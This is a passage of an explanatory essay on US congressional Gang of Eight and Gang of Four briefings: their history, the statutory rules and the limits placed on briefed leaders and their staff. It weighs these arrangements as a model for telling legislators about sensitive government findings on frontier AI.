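# Gang of Eight briefings as a model for giving legislators sensitive findings about frontier AI

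## How Congress is told about secret intelligence

The Gang of Eight is the informal name for eight leaders of the US Congress. Four of them lead their parties: the Speaker and the minority leader in the House, and the majority and minority leaders in the Senate. The other four are the senior Democrat and the senior Republican on each chamber's intelligence committee. Since 1980, a statute has let the President limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to these eight people. A covert action is a US government activity meant to influence conditions abroad while the government's role stays hidden, such as arming a rebel movement or secretly paying for propaganda before a foreign election. A briefing restricted to a few leaders is an exception. Ordinarily the President reports each covert action to the full membership of both intelligence committees, a rule that Congress took more than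 thirty years to arrive at.

### Classified information and who may see it

Most US government secrets originate in the executive branch. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), still the governing text in 2026, sets the rules for classifying information, which means restricting it to people with permission to see it. Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials delegated the power in writing may make the original decision to classify something. The government must own or control the information, or have had it produced. The information must also fall within one of eight subject categories, which cover covert action, intelligence sources, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, vulnerabilities in infrastructure, and weapons of mass destruction, among other subjects. The official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure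 could do to national security. Information is classified as Confidential if the expected damage is simply "damage", Secret if it is "serious damage", and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage". Officials may not classify something to hide a violation of law, to spare a person or an agency embarrassment, or to restrain competition.

Members of Congress do not need a security clearance. They get access to classified information automatically when they are elected, according to an Air Force instruction quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, a group that follows government secrecy. Congressional employees, by contrast, generally need a clearance and a signed nondisclosure agreement before they may read anything classified, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026).

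Members of Congress who are eligible to see secret intelligence do not automatically get access to it. Intelligence agencies normally report to two panels, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, and those panels control what is shared beyond them. In the House, the committee's chair decides, after consulting the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party), whether a member from outside the committee may read its files. The chair can grant full access, offer a briefing instead of the documents, or refuse the request.

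Under the U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions*, the President must keep both congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant planned ones. The Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* puts a similar duty on the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of agencies, but with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods. How much that qualification weakens the duty is debatable. According to Snider's *The Agency and the Hill*, a history the CIA published in 2008, when Congress first legislated on the point in 1980, the committees understood the allowance for sensitive matters as giving agencies latitude over how they shared a secret, but did not accept that it let them withhold one.

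### A few chairmen, 1947 to 1974

None of these arrangements existed when Congress created the CIA in 1947. The armed services and appropriations committees of each chamber added the new agency to their work, and each formed a small subcommittee for it, usually led by the full committee's chairman. In 1953 and 1954 the Senate Armed Services subcommittee had three members.

Richard Russell, a Democrat from Georgia, dominated the system in the Senate. He chaired the Armed Services Committee from 1951 to 1953 and from 1955 to 1969, and also sat on Appropriations. The two committees' CIA subcommittees eventually shared so many members that they met jointly, and they met rarely. On the most sensitive matters, the Director of Central Intelligence, who ran the CIA, met a chairman alone instead of the subcommittees, in an office or over breakfast, and often nobody wrote down what they said. The subcommittees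 had nowhere to store classified papers, so they returned them to the CIA.

The chairmen preferred this arrangement. In 1956 Senator Mike Mansfield of Montana proposed a joint intelligence committee with its own professional staff. Russell wrote in opposition that the CIA was the one agency in which Congress "must take some matters on faith". Leverett Saltonstall, the senior Republican on Armed Services, told the Senate that there were things about the agency he "would rather not have" known. The Senate rejected the proposal, 59 to 27. Russell and his allies wanted to protect their own authority, but they also regarded Congress as a political and sometimes chaotic body and feared that wider knowledge would wreck operations against the Soviet Union. The CIA often wanted more attention from the chairmen than it got. One former official told Snider, in *Sharing Secrets with Lawmakers* (1997),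 that in the early years "we practically had to beg them to hold hearings".

The subcommittees learned little. In 1959 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, briefed all four committees on Soviet strategic strength without telling them that the information came mainly from U-2 spy planes flying over Soviet territory. According to Snider, they found out in 1960, when the Soviets shot one down, and most members accepted Dulles's apology. As late as 1968, the four committees combined received eight briefings, according to CIA records. In 1966 J. William Fulbright, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, accepted Russell's invitation to sit in with the Armed Services subcommittee. He went once or twice and gave up, complaining that the CIA's people "never reveal anything of significance".

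A worse failure came in 1973. James Schlesinger, briefly the CIA's director, had ordered staff to report anything the agency had done that might be improper. Their reports formed a 693-page collection that insiders called the "Family Jewels". Schlesinger's successor, William Colby, stopped the practices he found most objectionable and told the chairmen of both armed services committees about the collection, along with Representative Lucien Nedzi, who ran the House subcommittee on the CIA. All of them agreed that the matter should stay quiet. Neither Congress as a whole nor the public heard of it until *The New York Times* published much of the story in December 1974.

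### The Hughes-Ryan Amendment and the investigations

By then Congress was angry about Chile. In 1970 President Nixon had ordered the CIA to keep Salvador Allende from becoming president, first with propaganda and political money and then by promoting a military coup. Snider found no sign in the agency's records that it had told any of its congressional subcommittees about this. In April 1974 Colby described the political operation to Nedzi's subcommittee, but the coup attempt to Nedzi alone. Another congressman, Michael Harrington, read the transcript and told the press what Colby had said.

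Congress responded in December 1974 with the Hughes-Ryan Amendment to the foreign aid law. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (2018) calls it the first statutory basis for notifying Congress of covert action. The amendment barred the CIA from spending money on a covert action unless the President personally determined, in a document known as a presidential finding, that the operation was important to national security. The President also had to give "timely notice" to the "appropriate committees", which at first were the armed services, appropriations and foreign affairs committees in each chamber. The two new intelligence committees later brought the number from six to eight.

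The CIA complained that the eight-committee system was unworkable, but in practice the number of people briefed could be small. A former staff director of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee recalled short oral briefings for the chairman, the ranking member and one or two aides, none of whom could tell the other members anything. Practice must have varied, though, because Senator Dick Clark of Iowa, who sat on that committee but didn't lead it, heard about the CIA's support for two factions in Angola's civil war. Clark travelled to Africa in August 1975 and came to worry that the operation had tied the United States to South Africa's apartheid government. He then wrote the amendment that cut off the money. President Ford signed it in February 1976, and it was the first time Congress had ended a covert action by refusing to fund it.

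Meanwhile, the *Times* story had led each chamber to open an investigation, under Senator Frank Church and Representative Otis Pike. Nedzi had been the House's first choice to lead its inquiry, but lost the job when colleagues learned that he had known about the "Family Jewels" and done nothing. Church's members and staff interviewed 800 people and held 250 closed hearings and 21 public ones, according to the Senate history page *Church Committee Created*. They uncovered abuses at the CIA, the FBI, the Internal Revenue Service and the National Security Agency. The Senate Historical Office highlights two National Security Agency projects unknown to the public, SHAMROCK and MINARET, which monitored wire communications to and from the United States. The committee also counted more than 900 major covert action projects and several thousand smaller ones between 1961 and 1975, three-quarters of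 which nobody outside the CIA had ever reviewed.

Church had likened the CIA to a "rogue elephant". Pike's committee found nearly the opposite, that the agency was "utterly responsive to the instructions of the President" and his national security adviser. The disagreement matters for the design of oversight because tighter White House control might have been enough if the CIA was acting outside presidential control, but only a body outside the executive branch could check it if it was doing what presidents wanted.

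The Senate created its intelligence committee on May 19, 1976, by 72 votes to 22. Mansfield, by then majority leader, had been the first senator to propose one, more than twenty years earlier, according to the Senate Historical Office's *The Senate Creates the Select Committee on Intelligence* (2026). The House followed in July 1977, by 227 votes to 171. Some liberal Democrats voted against the House committee because they thought it would restore the old practice of secret oversight by an elite few.

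Before the investigations, ten or twelve legislators had access to CIA information at any given time. The new committees had 28 members, secure rooms for documents and, within two years, about 70 staff. The duty to keep the committees "fully and currently informed" began as non-binding language in the Senate's 1976 resolution, and the House left it out of its own. In January 1978 President Carter ordered the agencies to meet it, which Snider takes as a sign that the administration had come to trust the committees with secrets.

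### Why Congress added the eight-leader option

The Iran hostage crisis showed the limits of that trust. On November 4, 1979, Iranian students overran the US embassy in Tehran and took 66 Americans hostage. Six others escaped and hid in the homes of two Canadian diplomats. In January 1980 a CIA team posing as a film crew got the six out with disguises and false papers. In April the US military, with heavy CIA involvement, launched a much larger operation to free the hostages in the embassy. Commanders called it off after three helicopters developed mechanical trouble. Another helicopter then collided with a refuelling aircraft in the desert, killing American servicemen.

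Both operations counted as covert actions under the Hughes-Ryan Amendment because neither was meant to gather intelligence. Carter told no committee about either until it was over. Stansfield Turner, then CIA director, later wrote that committee members "were not happy, but were understanding". But Birch Bayh, the Indiana Democrat who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, took the silence as a sign that the administration did not trust the committee. He suggested that in future a smaller group might hear in advance, "so at least somebody in the oversight mechanism" would know.

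Later that year Congress passed the Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980, which was partly a bargain. The act cut the number of committees entitled to reports of covert action from eight to two, as the CIA had wanted since 1977. In return, Congress got the "fully and currently informed" duty written into statute. The act also let the President notify only the eight leaders when "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States" made that essential.

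How far the rescue attempt led to that last provision is partly a matter of inference. The provision's sponsors could not cite the Iranian operations in public because the CIA's part in them was still secret, but Snider thinks the operations "clearly formed the backdrop". Erwin (2013), in *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, a Congressional Research Service study, says only that sentiments like Bayh's appear to have contributed.

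The sponsors' intentions are better documented. They described notifying only the eight leaders as an option for rare cases, which would preserve secrecy while letting the President consult experienced leaders beforehand and share the burden of a hard decision. Walter Huddleston, who managed the bill on the Senate floor, said that the full committees would learn of an operation when the eight leaders judged the time right. Erwin takes this to mean a short delay while an operation was under way. Notice to eight people was a gain for Congress compared with Carter's silence in April 1980, but a loss compared with the duty to inform 28. Much of the later dispute over restricted briefings is about which comparison is fair.

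### Findings about artificial intelligence

Government work on artificial intelligence now produces secrets. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, starts from the premise that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". It sets up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, according to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). An AI finding here means a result about a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) or its models, reached by a government inspector, tester or investigator. It is unrelated to a presidential finding. A tester might discover that a model can break into control equipment that many power companies use, or that it gives working help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. An inspector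 might learn that a developer's security would not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing its best model. Publishing the details could help an attacker, yet legislators can hardly write sensible law on testing, security or liability without knowing at least the substance. Somebody in Congress therefore has to be told, and the 1980 arrangement is one existing way to decide who.

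## The rule that limits notice to eight leaders

The option that Congress created in 1980 is now in section 3093 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*. Congress rewrote the section in 1991, after the Iran-Contra affair, in which the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to raise money for rebels in Nicaragua. The rules on who must be told what took their present form in 2010.

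### The presidential finding

The President must now determine in a written finding that a covert action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. If there is no time to write the finding, someone must record the decision as the President makes it, and the written finding must follow within 48 hours. Outside that emergency exception, a finding cannot approve something that has already happened. A finding can never authorise a violation of the Constitution or a statute.

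The document must name each agency that will fund the action or take a significant part in it, and state whether the government expects to use outsiders who are not subject to its rules. A neighbouring section of the Code extends the 1974 ban to every agency, so none may spend money on the action before the presidential finding exists.

Congress excluded from the definition of covert action traditional counterintelligence, traditional diplomatic and military activities, traditional law enforcement, and operations whose main purpose is to gather intelligence. These exclusions matter because notice can be limited to eight leaders only for covert actions, and officials do not always agree on what counts as one. In 2009 Secrecy News, a publication of the Federation of American Scientists, noted that a serving Director of National Intelligence and a former CIA director appeared to disagree over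 whether the agency's interrogation programme had been a covert action.

The President must tell Congress about a covert action but does not need its consent. According to Erwin, Senator Howard Baker insisted on a provision in the 1980 law making clear that Congress could not approve or reject a particular operation.

### Who must be told, and on what grounds

Ordinarily, the President reports a presidential finding in writing to both intelligence committees as soon as possible after approving it and before the action begins. The President may tell only the Gang of Eight after determining that extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests make limited access essential, a test unchanged since 1980. The President may add other members of the congressional leadership, so eight is a minimum. The group always has four members from each party, whichever party controls Congress. *After Good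 Faith* (Curlee, 2026) discusses the election of November 3, 2026, in which Democrats won both chambers. They gained the Speakership and both committee chairs for the next Congress, but the group will still be evenly split.

When the President restricts notice, the chair of each intelligence committee receives a signed copy of the presidential finding, as in an ordinary case. The President must also provide a written statement of the reasons for limiting access, but the statute does not specify who receives it.

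The President alone decides whether circumstances are extraordinary enough, and the statute defines neither "extraordinary circumstances" nor "vital interests". In 1991 the House and Senate negotiators who settled the final text of that year's intelligence bill tried to narrow the test. In their report on the U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991* (1991), they reserved the option of limiting notice to the eight leaders for a covert action "of such extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life" that as few people as possible should know of it. They also expected the executive branch to limit which of its own officials knew in the same way.

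The eight leaders can check that second expectation by asking how many people in the executive branch know about the operation. If several hundred officials and contractors do, it is hard to argue that adding a few dozen legislators would make the group too large. A President could still argue that legislators pose a different kind of risk, but that argument would rest on distrust of Congress rather than the size of the group.

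The conferees' standard is only guidance, because Congress did not put "risk to life" into the statute. A President can therefore meet the legal test with an operation that endangers nobody but would embarrass an ally. There is also little evidence about how Presidents have acted in practice. In 2013, Erwin listed basic questions that the public record left open, including whether administrations had limited these briefings to highly sensitive covert actions and whether they had given the required reasons.

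### Changes after the first notice

The President must give written notice of any significant change to an approved covert action, and of any significant new undertaking under an existing presidential finding, because an operation can begin with a radio station and end in an armed uprising. If the original notice went only to the eight leaders, the President may limit this notice to them too.

Since 2010 the statute has listed six factors for the President to consider in deciding whether an undertaking is significant. They are a significant risk of loss of life, an expansion of existing authorities, the spending of significant funds, a need to notify Congress under the separate rules on intelligence funding, a significant risk of exposing sources or methods, and a foreseeable risk of serious diplomatic damage if the activity were disclosed. The President still makes the decision, and an undertaking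 that meets one of the six is not automatically significant.

### What the full committees learn

The President must tell all the other members of the intelligence committees when a presidential finding, or a notice of a significant change, has gone only to the eight leaders. The President must also give them a "general description" of the finding or notice, consistent with the reasons for not yet fully informing them.

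How much members learn from the description depends on the administration. The statute sets no minimum content or deadline for it, and a sentence naming a region and a broad purpose might be enough. But a member who knows that a secret exists can press the chair about it, ask why the restriction is necessary and notice if the restriction never ends. Before 2010, the law did not guarantee that members would know even that a secret existed. The President must also keep a record of which members of Congress received each presidential finding or notice and when, which makes it harder for either side to dispute years later who knew.

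### The 180-day rule

Within 180 days of limiting notice to the eight leaders, the President must either give all members of both intelligence committees access to the presidential finding or submit a new statement that extraordinary circumstances still make the limit essential.

Under the statute, the new statement goes to the "Members of Congress specified in paragraph (2)", the paragraph that lists the eight leaders. Erwin mistakenly describes it as going to all committee members. That would let the excluded members judge whether the case for secrecy still held, but under the actual text only the eight leaders see the reasons.

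The 180 days run from the date of the statement of reasons, not from the President's signature. Each new statement starts another 180 days, and the statute sets no limit on the number of renewals. To see how the dates work, suppose the CIA plans to help a resistance group sabotage a hostile government's missile factory, at first by corrupting its software.

| Date | What happens | What Congress knows |
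|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | The President signs the presidential finding. | Nothing yet |
| March 4 | The President reports it to the eight leaders and submits written reasons for limiting access. Both committee chairs receive signed copies. The other committee members receive a notice that the eight have been told, with a general description. | Eight leaders know the plan; the other committee members know that a plan exists |
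| March 10 | The sabotage begins. | No change |
| June 10 | The President decides to let the group use explosives, which could kill factory workers, and gives the eight leaders written notice and reasons for limiting access to it. The other members receive a general description. | Eight leaders know about the explosives |
| August 31 | Day 180 after the March 4 statement. The President must open the presidential finding to all committee members or send the eight leaders new reasons. | Either both full committees know the plan, or the limit continues |

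If the President submits new reasons on August 31, the next deadline falls on February 27, 2028. The June notice has a separate deadline of December 7, 2027, because the statute applies the rule to notices of significant changes as well as to presidential findings. An administration could therefore disclose the original plan to the committees in August and keep notice of the explosives restricted until December or later.

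The rule does require officials to review the restriction about twice a year and sign their decision. At his 2011 confirmation as CIA director, David Petraeus said it required "reconsideration" of any limited notice within 180 days, though the President could still continue the restriction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (2013). The requirement offers some protection against secrecy that continues only through inattention, but little if an administration wants to maintain it.

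### When not even the eight hear in advance

The statute also provides for cases in which the President tells nobody in Congress beforehand, as Carter did with the Iran rescue operations. The President must then "fully inform" the intelligence committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why there was no prior notice.

Oddly, a President who tells the eight leaders in advance may keep everyone else out for 180 days or longer, but if the President tells no one in advance, Erwin concludes, the later notice must apparently go to both full committees. Congress seems to have had in mind an operation, such as a rescue, that needed complete secrecy only briefly at the start.

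The statute applies the "timely fashion" duty only when the President has reported the presidential finding to neither the committees nor the eight. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) instead attaches the duty to every notice limited to the eight. If that reading were correct, the full committees would be entitled to prompt information in every restricted case, and the 180-day rule would have little effect.

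Nobody has settled how long "timely" is. In *Intelligence Oversight*, a study of the 1991 law, Conner writes that Congress and the President struggle over two main points in covert action: the timing of notice and how closely Congress supervises the CIA's management of operations. President George H. W. Bush vetoed an earlier version of the bill. The Senate Intelligence Committee described the 1991 replacement as virtually identical apart from one provision.

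The administration held that the Constitution let the President withhold notice for as long as he thought necessary. The conferees thought "timely" meant "within a few days". Bush wrote to the chair of the House committee that he expected to give notice within a few days in the rare cases where he had not given it beforehand. He added that any longer delay would rest on his constitutional authority. The conferees printed the letter in their report and called his stated intention the appropriate way to proceed. They also conceded that a statute could not stop a President from claiming a constitutional right to wait longer.

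Both sides could accept this because neither gave up its claim. Congress got a statement of how President Bush intended to act, and he kept the right to act otherwise. Robert Gates, his nominee to run the CIA, went further. Erwin recounts that Gates thought an administration should withhold notice for a few days at most and said he would consider resigning if it withheld notice for longer. His promise did not bind his successors, and the 2010 amendments left the words "timely fashion" unchanged.

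### The House tries to take over the decision

In 2009 the House intelligence committee proposed that the President no longer decide who in Congress received sensitive notices. Its version of H.R. 2701, the annual intelligence authorisation bill, removed the eight-leader provision and had each intelligence committee write its own procedures for receiving such notices. A committee could still have limited notice of certain operations to its chair and ranking member, but it would have done so under its own rules.

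The Senate sponsors of the 1980 law expected the committees to adopt procedures for passing information from the eight leaders to other members. The Senate report that year suggested that a committee might designate certain members to receive highly sensitive information on its behalf. Erwin found no such procedures in the rules that the committees later adopted. Members of Congress said that the executive branch had insisted on the restrictions used in practice.

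The Obama administration objected on July 8, 2009, in the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2009). It warned that the President's senior advisers would recommend a veto if the final bill kept the House committee's language. It argued that the change would "run afoul of tradition by restricting an important established means" of protecting the most sensitive intelligence activities.

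Tradition was a good argument for letting the President limit the first notice. Congress itself had given the President that power in 1980, and presidents of both parties had held it for almost thirty years. Tradition was a weaker argument for letting the President control how long the limit lasted, since the sponsors had meant the eight leaders to decide when the committees should hear the rest.

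House leaders had scheduled a vote for July 9 but withdrew the bill. A bulletin from the Republican Study Committee (2010), a group of conservative House members, attributed the withdrawal to the veto threat and to a public quarrel in which Speaker Nancy Pelosi accused the CIA of misleading Congress. The threat was therefore probably not the only cause of the delay.

The Senate committee took the more modest course of keeping the eight-leader structure and tightening the reporting around it. On September 27, 2010, senators explained on the floor a further amendment meant to ensure that somebody would review the basis for each restricted notice (Congressional Record, 2010). The House accepted the Senate's approach, and President Obama signed the bill on October 7.

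The 2010 law required the statement of reasons to be in writing and introduced the 180-day rule. It also required that the remaining committee members be notified and given a general description, listed factors for judging which undertakings are significant, and required a record of who heard what and when. The law now expressly lets the committees request the legal basis for a covert action. In return, the President kept the decision that the House committee had tried to take away.

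Even the meaning of the new duties was partly negotiable. In the White House's *Statement by the President on the Intelligence Authorization Act*, issued at the signing, Obama referred to a September 27 letter to Congress from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The letter explained how his administration understood the section containing the notice changes.

Congress has changed little in the law since then. In 2014 it required the President to prepare a written plan for responding to the unauthorised disclosure of each type of covert activity. Amendments in 2019 and 2023 corrected the layout and one word. In July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee (2026) listed the main measures in its bill for the coming year. Several concerned AI, but none changed the eight-leader rule.

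### The Gang of Four

Much intelligence work is not covert action. Tapping a foreign ministry's telephones, for example, is meant to collect information rather than influence events. For especially sensitive activities of this kind, agencies often brief only the Gang of Four (also called the Four Corners), which consists of the senior member of each party on each of the two intelligence committees.

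No statute creates this group, and neither committee's rules mention it. The practice is older than the committees, and in the late 1970s it covered covert action too. After Congress created the eight-leader option in 1980, the smaller briefings generally covered other matters, mainly intelligence collection programmes.

Agencies defend the practice by citing their general duty to report to the committees, which includes an allowance for sensitive sources and methods. In 1991 Congress extended that allowance to "other exceptionally sensitive matters". The accompanying Senate report gave two examples that it said the committees did not routinely need: the operational details of military deployments and extraordinarily sensitive diplomatic contacts. James Clapper, as nominee for Director of National Intelligence, interpreted the allowance much as the committees had in 1980, and thought that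 briefing only the chair and vice chair could be appropriate in rare circumstances. Leon Panetta, nominated to run the CIA, gave the example of information whose disclosure would put lives at risk. He promised to discuss with the committee leaders when the other members should be told.

That is a courtesy, not a legal protection. In a Gang of Four briefing, the President does not have to determine that vital interests are at stake or provide written reasons. No one has to tell the other members that a briefing took place, and no deadline applies. Some critics consider the practice unlawful because Congress wrote an exception only for covert action, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2013 study. But committee leaders have generally accepted it for decades, and the words "due regard" in the reporting duty are vague enough to give it some legal support.

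Committee leaders have sometimes decided on their own to tell other members. Birch Bayh recalled that the President had told him about certain matters without telling the Senate committee. He and Barry Goldwater, the vice chair, kept some of them to themselves and took a couple of others to the full committee.

The line between the two groups is not strict in practice. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2023 study, administrations also brief the full Gang of Eight on particularly sensitive activities that are not covert actions, although the statute does not provide for this. The presence of all eight leaders therefore does not prove that the section 3093 safeguards apply, because those depend on the subject of the briefing.

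### Why the rule does not reach AI findings

A test result about an AI model is not a covert action. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier AI models, discovers that an American company's model can write working attack code, no agency has tried to influence conditions abroad. The President therefore has no covert action finding to report and no notice to limit to eight leaders. Classifying the test result as Top Secret would not bring it under section 3093.

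The wider duty to keep the intelligence committees informed covers "intelligence activities", which the U.S. Code (2015) defines only as including covert actions and financial intelligence activities. A safety test by a civilian body does not fit easily within that term, but other AI findings might. If the National Security Agency learned from intercepted messages that a foreign service had stolen a developer's model, its collection would be an intelligence activity, and the agency would normally report to the full committees or, by custom, to the Gang of Four. If the CIA then used a flaw in a foreign model to sabotage a weapons programme, that operation would need a presidential finding, and the eight-leader option would become available.

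A 2012 dispute shows how unclear the duty to report can be. The FBI was investigating a possible hack of an email account belonging to Petraeus, then the CIA's director, when it discovered the extramarital affair that led him to resign. The intelligence committees received no notice before the resignation became public. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate committee, wanted to know why, since she considered the matter operationally sensitive. The Congressional Research Service noted that the duty to report depended on whether the event counted as an intelligence activity. The affair did not, but a possible compromise of the CIA director's email had obvious intelligence consequences. An FBI investigation of a break-in at an AI company could raise the same question.

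An administration may still brief the eight leaders on an AI finding, as it does on other matters outside covert action. The obligations in section 3093 would not apply, so the leaders could not cite it to demand written reasons or a review after 180 days.

Congress can write a separate notice rule for a particular subject. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requires the FBI director to notify the Gang of Eight and the chairs and ranking members of both judiciary committees, twelve people in all, within 15 days of starting any counterintelligence assessment or investigation of a federal candidate or officeholder. The director may leave out a leader who is a target. Unlike section 3093, this provision makes notice to leaders the standard arrangement and sets no deadline for telling anyone else.

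For AI, the Senate Intelligence Committee has so far preferred a wider audience than the eight leaders. Its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) summarises a pending bill that would require reports to both full intelligence committees on intelligence agencies' new uses of AI before they are deployed, and on the proliferation risks of exporting AI technology. The provisions it summarises mostly concern the government's own use of AI and the security of the technology. They would not create a general duty to tell Congress what government testers find at a frontier AI developer.

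## What briefed leaders and their staff may do with the information

Section 3093 determines who hears about a sensitive covert action but barely covers what they may do afterwards. Jane Harman, a California Democrat who joined the Gang of Eight in 2003 as ranking member of the House intelligence committee, found that in practice she could do very little. In December 2005 President George W. Bush confirmed that the National Security Agency had a secret surveillance programme, and on January 4 Harman (2006) sent him a letter of complaint. She wrote that the eight leaders "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel" or talk to committee colleagues about what they have heard. In a later statement quoted in Emptywheel's *Jane Harman v Jello Jay Compare and Contrast* (2008), a post on a national security blog, she recalled that she could not discuss the programme with anyone, including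 the committee's professional staff.

Harman also argued that the restriction was illegal. The programme collected intelligence, which the definition of covert action excludes, so she said the President could not limit notice of it to eight people. She added that Congress had already chosen the two intelligence committees as a small group to handle secrets for the rest of its members. White House spokeswoman Dana Perino replied that "Congress was briefed appropriately", according to CBS News' *Key Dem*, and the administration pointed to more than a dozen briefings.

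Protecting the secret may not have been the only reason for keeping the other members out. In a statement that February, Harman (2006) said that General Michael Hayden, who had run the National Security Agency when the programme began, was ready to brief the full House committee the day after Bush's public confirmation. She said the White House chief of staff, Andrew Card, refused permission.

### How much of this is law

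The eight-leader rule in the U.S. Code does not mention notes, lawyers or conversations with colleagues. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2013 study, arguably no statute restricts how committee leaders share a restricted briefing with their own members, and apparently none governs whether cleared staff may have the information. In 2009, the Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* concluded that if the ban on sharing was mostly convention, the House's attempt to rewrite the law that year might have been unnecessary.

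According to Erwin, Walter Huddleston was relying on a sentence in the bill when he said in 1980 that the eight would decide when to tell the committees. The sentence required the President and the committees to "each establish such procedures as may be necessary" to carry out the reporting rules. In 2006 Representative Peter Hoekstra, the Michigan Republican who chaired the House committee, used the same sentence to defend withholding the information from the full committee.

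Alfred Cumming, a Congressional Research Service analyst, had written that the limited briefings on the surveillance programme appeared inconsistent with the duty to inform the committees. Hoekstra replied in a letter from the House Intelligence Committee (2006) that he and the ranking member had received full briefings, under practices the committee and the President had developed together. He also argued that no statute required officials to brief individual members, and that chairs had long accepted legally required reports on behalf of their committees.

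The quotation in Hoekstra's letter leaves out the word "each". The full sentence fits Huddleston's reading better, because each committee would write its own procedures without having to negotiate them with the President. Hoekstra still had a point about custom, since a committee that lets its chair receive reports for everyone has in effect adopted an unwritten procedure.

Leaders obey the restrictions mainly because briefers set them as conditions. Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote his 2003 protest to the White House by hand because he could not show it to staff, The Washington Times (2005) reported. He later said that the administration had forbidden the briefed members to tell colleagues, according to beSpacific's *AG, VP Issue Statements on Legal Underpinnings of Electronic Surveillance Program*. Representative Silvestre Reyes, a Texas Democrat who later chaired the House committee, said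 that he could not bring lawyers or subject experts to restricted briefings during the Bush administration. "We were at a huge disadvantage," he recalled, because the administration and the agencies "called the shots". A leader who told a committee colleague anyway would probably break no statute, but might hear less at the next briefing.

Congress's own rules also restrict sharing, mostly with people outside the committees. The *Standing Orders of the Senate* forbid members and staff to disclose classified information that the intelligence committee has decided to keep secret, except in a closed session of the Senate or through the committee's own procedure. That procedure lets the committee share information with other senators if it keeps a written record of who received what. These rules do not clearly stop a chair from telling the committee's own members, as Birch Bayh sometimes did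 in the late 1970s. In the House, the committee's chair and ranking member have reportedly agreed at times to tell their party leaders about a Gang of Four briefing.

### "Read and return"

Conditions of this kind were still in use in February 2026, when Inspector General Christopher Fox had a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, hand-delivered to the eight leaders on a "read and return" basis. They had to give it back and could not take notes. An intelligence employee had made the complaint in May 2025, alleging that someone had limited the distribution of a highly classified report for political reasons. Gabbard's office denied the allegations, and Fox's predecessor found that the one about the report's distribution did not appear credible.

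The underlying intelligence was more tightly held than the complaint. Fox told Congress that the intelligence would ordinarily reach the eight only in oral briefings, under longstanding guidance from the security office of the agency that produced it. Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), a letter from the employee's lawyers, quotes Fox's statement. On Fox's account, guidance that Congress did not write normally determines whether its leaders see a document or only hear about it.

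Notes were banned, but some staff could read the complaint. The inspector general's office confirmed that it had given some lawmakers and their staff access, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate committee, said the eight had spent six months negotiating to see it. On February 24, they were still waiting for the intelligence report that the complaint was about, according to a letter released by Senator Warner's office (2026). The letter included a request that the agency give the report to the eight "immediately" unless it had a valid claim of privilege.

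### Who on the staff can hold a clearance

Even if an administration allowed every leader to consult staff, Congress's own rules would still limit who may hold a clearance. According to a May 2026 Congressional Research Service report, a House member may have at most two cleared staff in the personal office. Neither may have access to sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence that agencies keep in separate channels, each with its own list of approved readers. The ban includes any aide whom a member shares with a committee. A House member's national security adviser can therefore hold a Top Secret clearance and still be ineligible for much of the material in restricted briefings.

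Senators also get two cleared personal staff. They may add a cleared system administrator and one person on loan from an executive agency who already holds a clearance there. Senators on Armed Services, Foreign Relations, Homeland Security and two appropriations subcommittees may have one more cleared aide. The majority or minority leader can waive the limits. The Congressional Research Service lists no Senate equivalent of the House ban on compartmented access. Both chambers tell their members to keep cleared staff to "the absolute minimum".

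Committees have more flexibility in getting staff cleared. The chair decides which positions need a clearance and makes the requests. The rules that the Congressional Research Service describes set no fixed number per committee. Formally, the minority party's experts therefore depend on a chair from the other party for their clearances. In the House, an aide must work for the committee that sponsors the clearance. The Senate intelligence committee determines the clearances of its own staff after consulting the Director of National Intelligence.

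Before seeing classified information, every House member, officer and employee must swear not to disclose it except as the House or its rules allow. They must take this oath once in each two-year Congress. Senators take no secrecy oath, but Senate staff sign a nondisclosure agreement when they receive a clearance. Senate intelligence committee staff also agree, in writing and under oath, to follow the Senate's security rules during and after their employment.

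The rules also limit where leaders can keep and discuss the information. Senators may not keep Top Secret papers in their personal offices or discuss anything above Secret there. In the House, Top Secret material must stay in a certified secure room. A leader who wants to discuss such a document with an adviser must therefore do so in a secure space.

The four intelligence committee leaders in the Gang of Eight have aides with the right clearances, but they may not be able to bring those aides to a briefing. A clearance makes an aide eligible to hear a secret, but the administration chooses whom to admit to a restricted briefing. Erwin writes that administrations have sometimes let the committees' staff directors into Gang of Four briefings, much as one or two senior aides often sat in during the 1970s. Reyes's experience suggests that a later administration could refuse to admit them.

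### Objecting to the President

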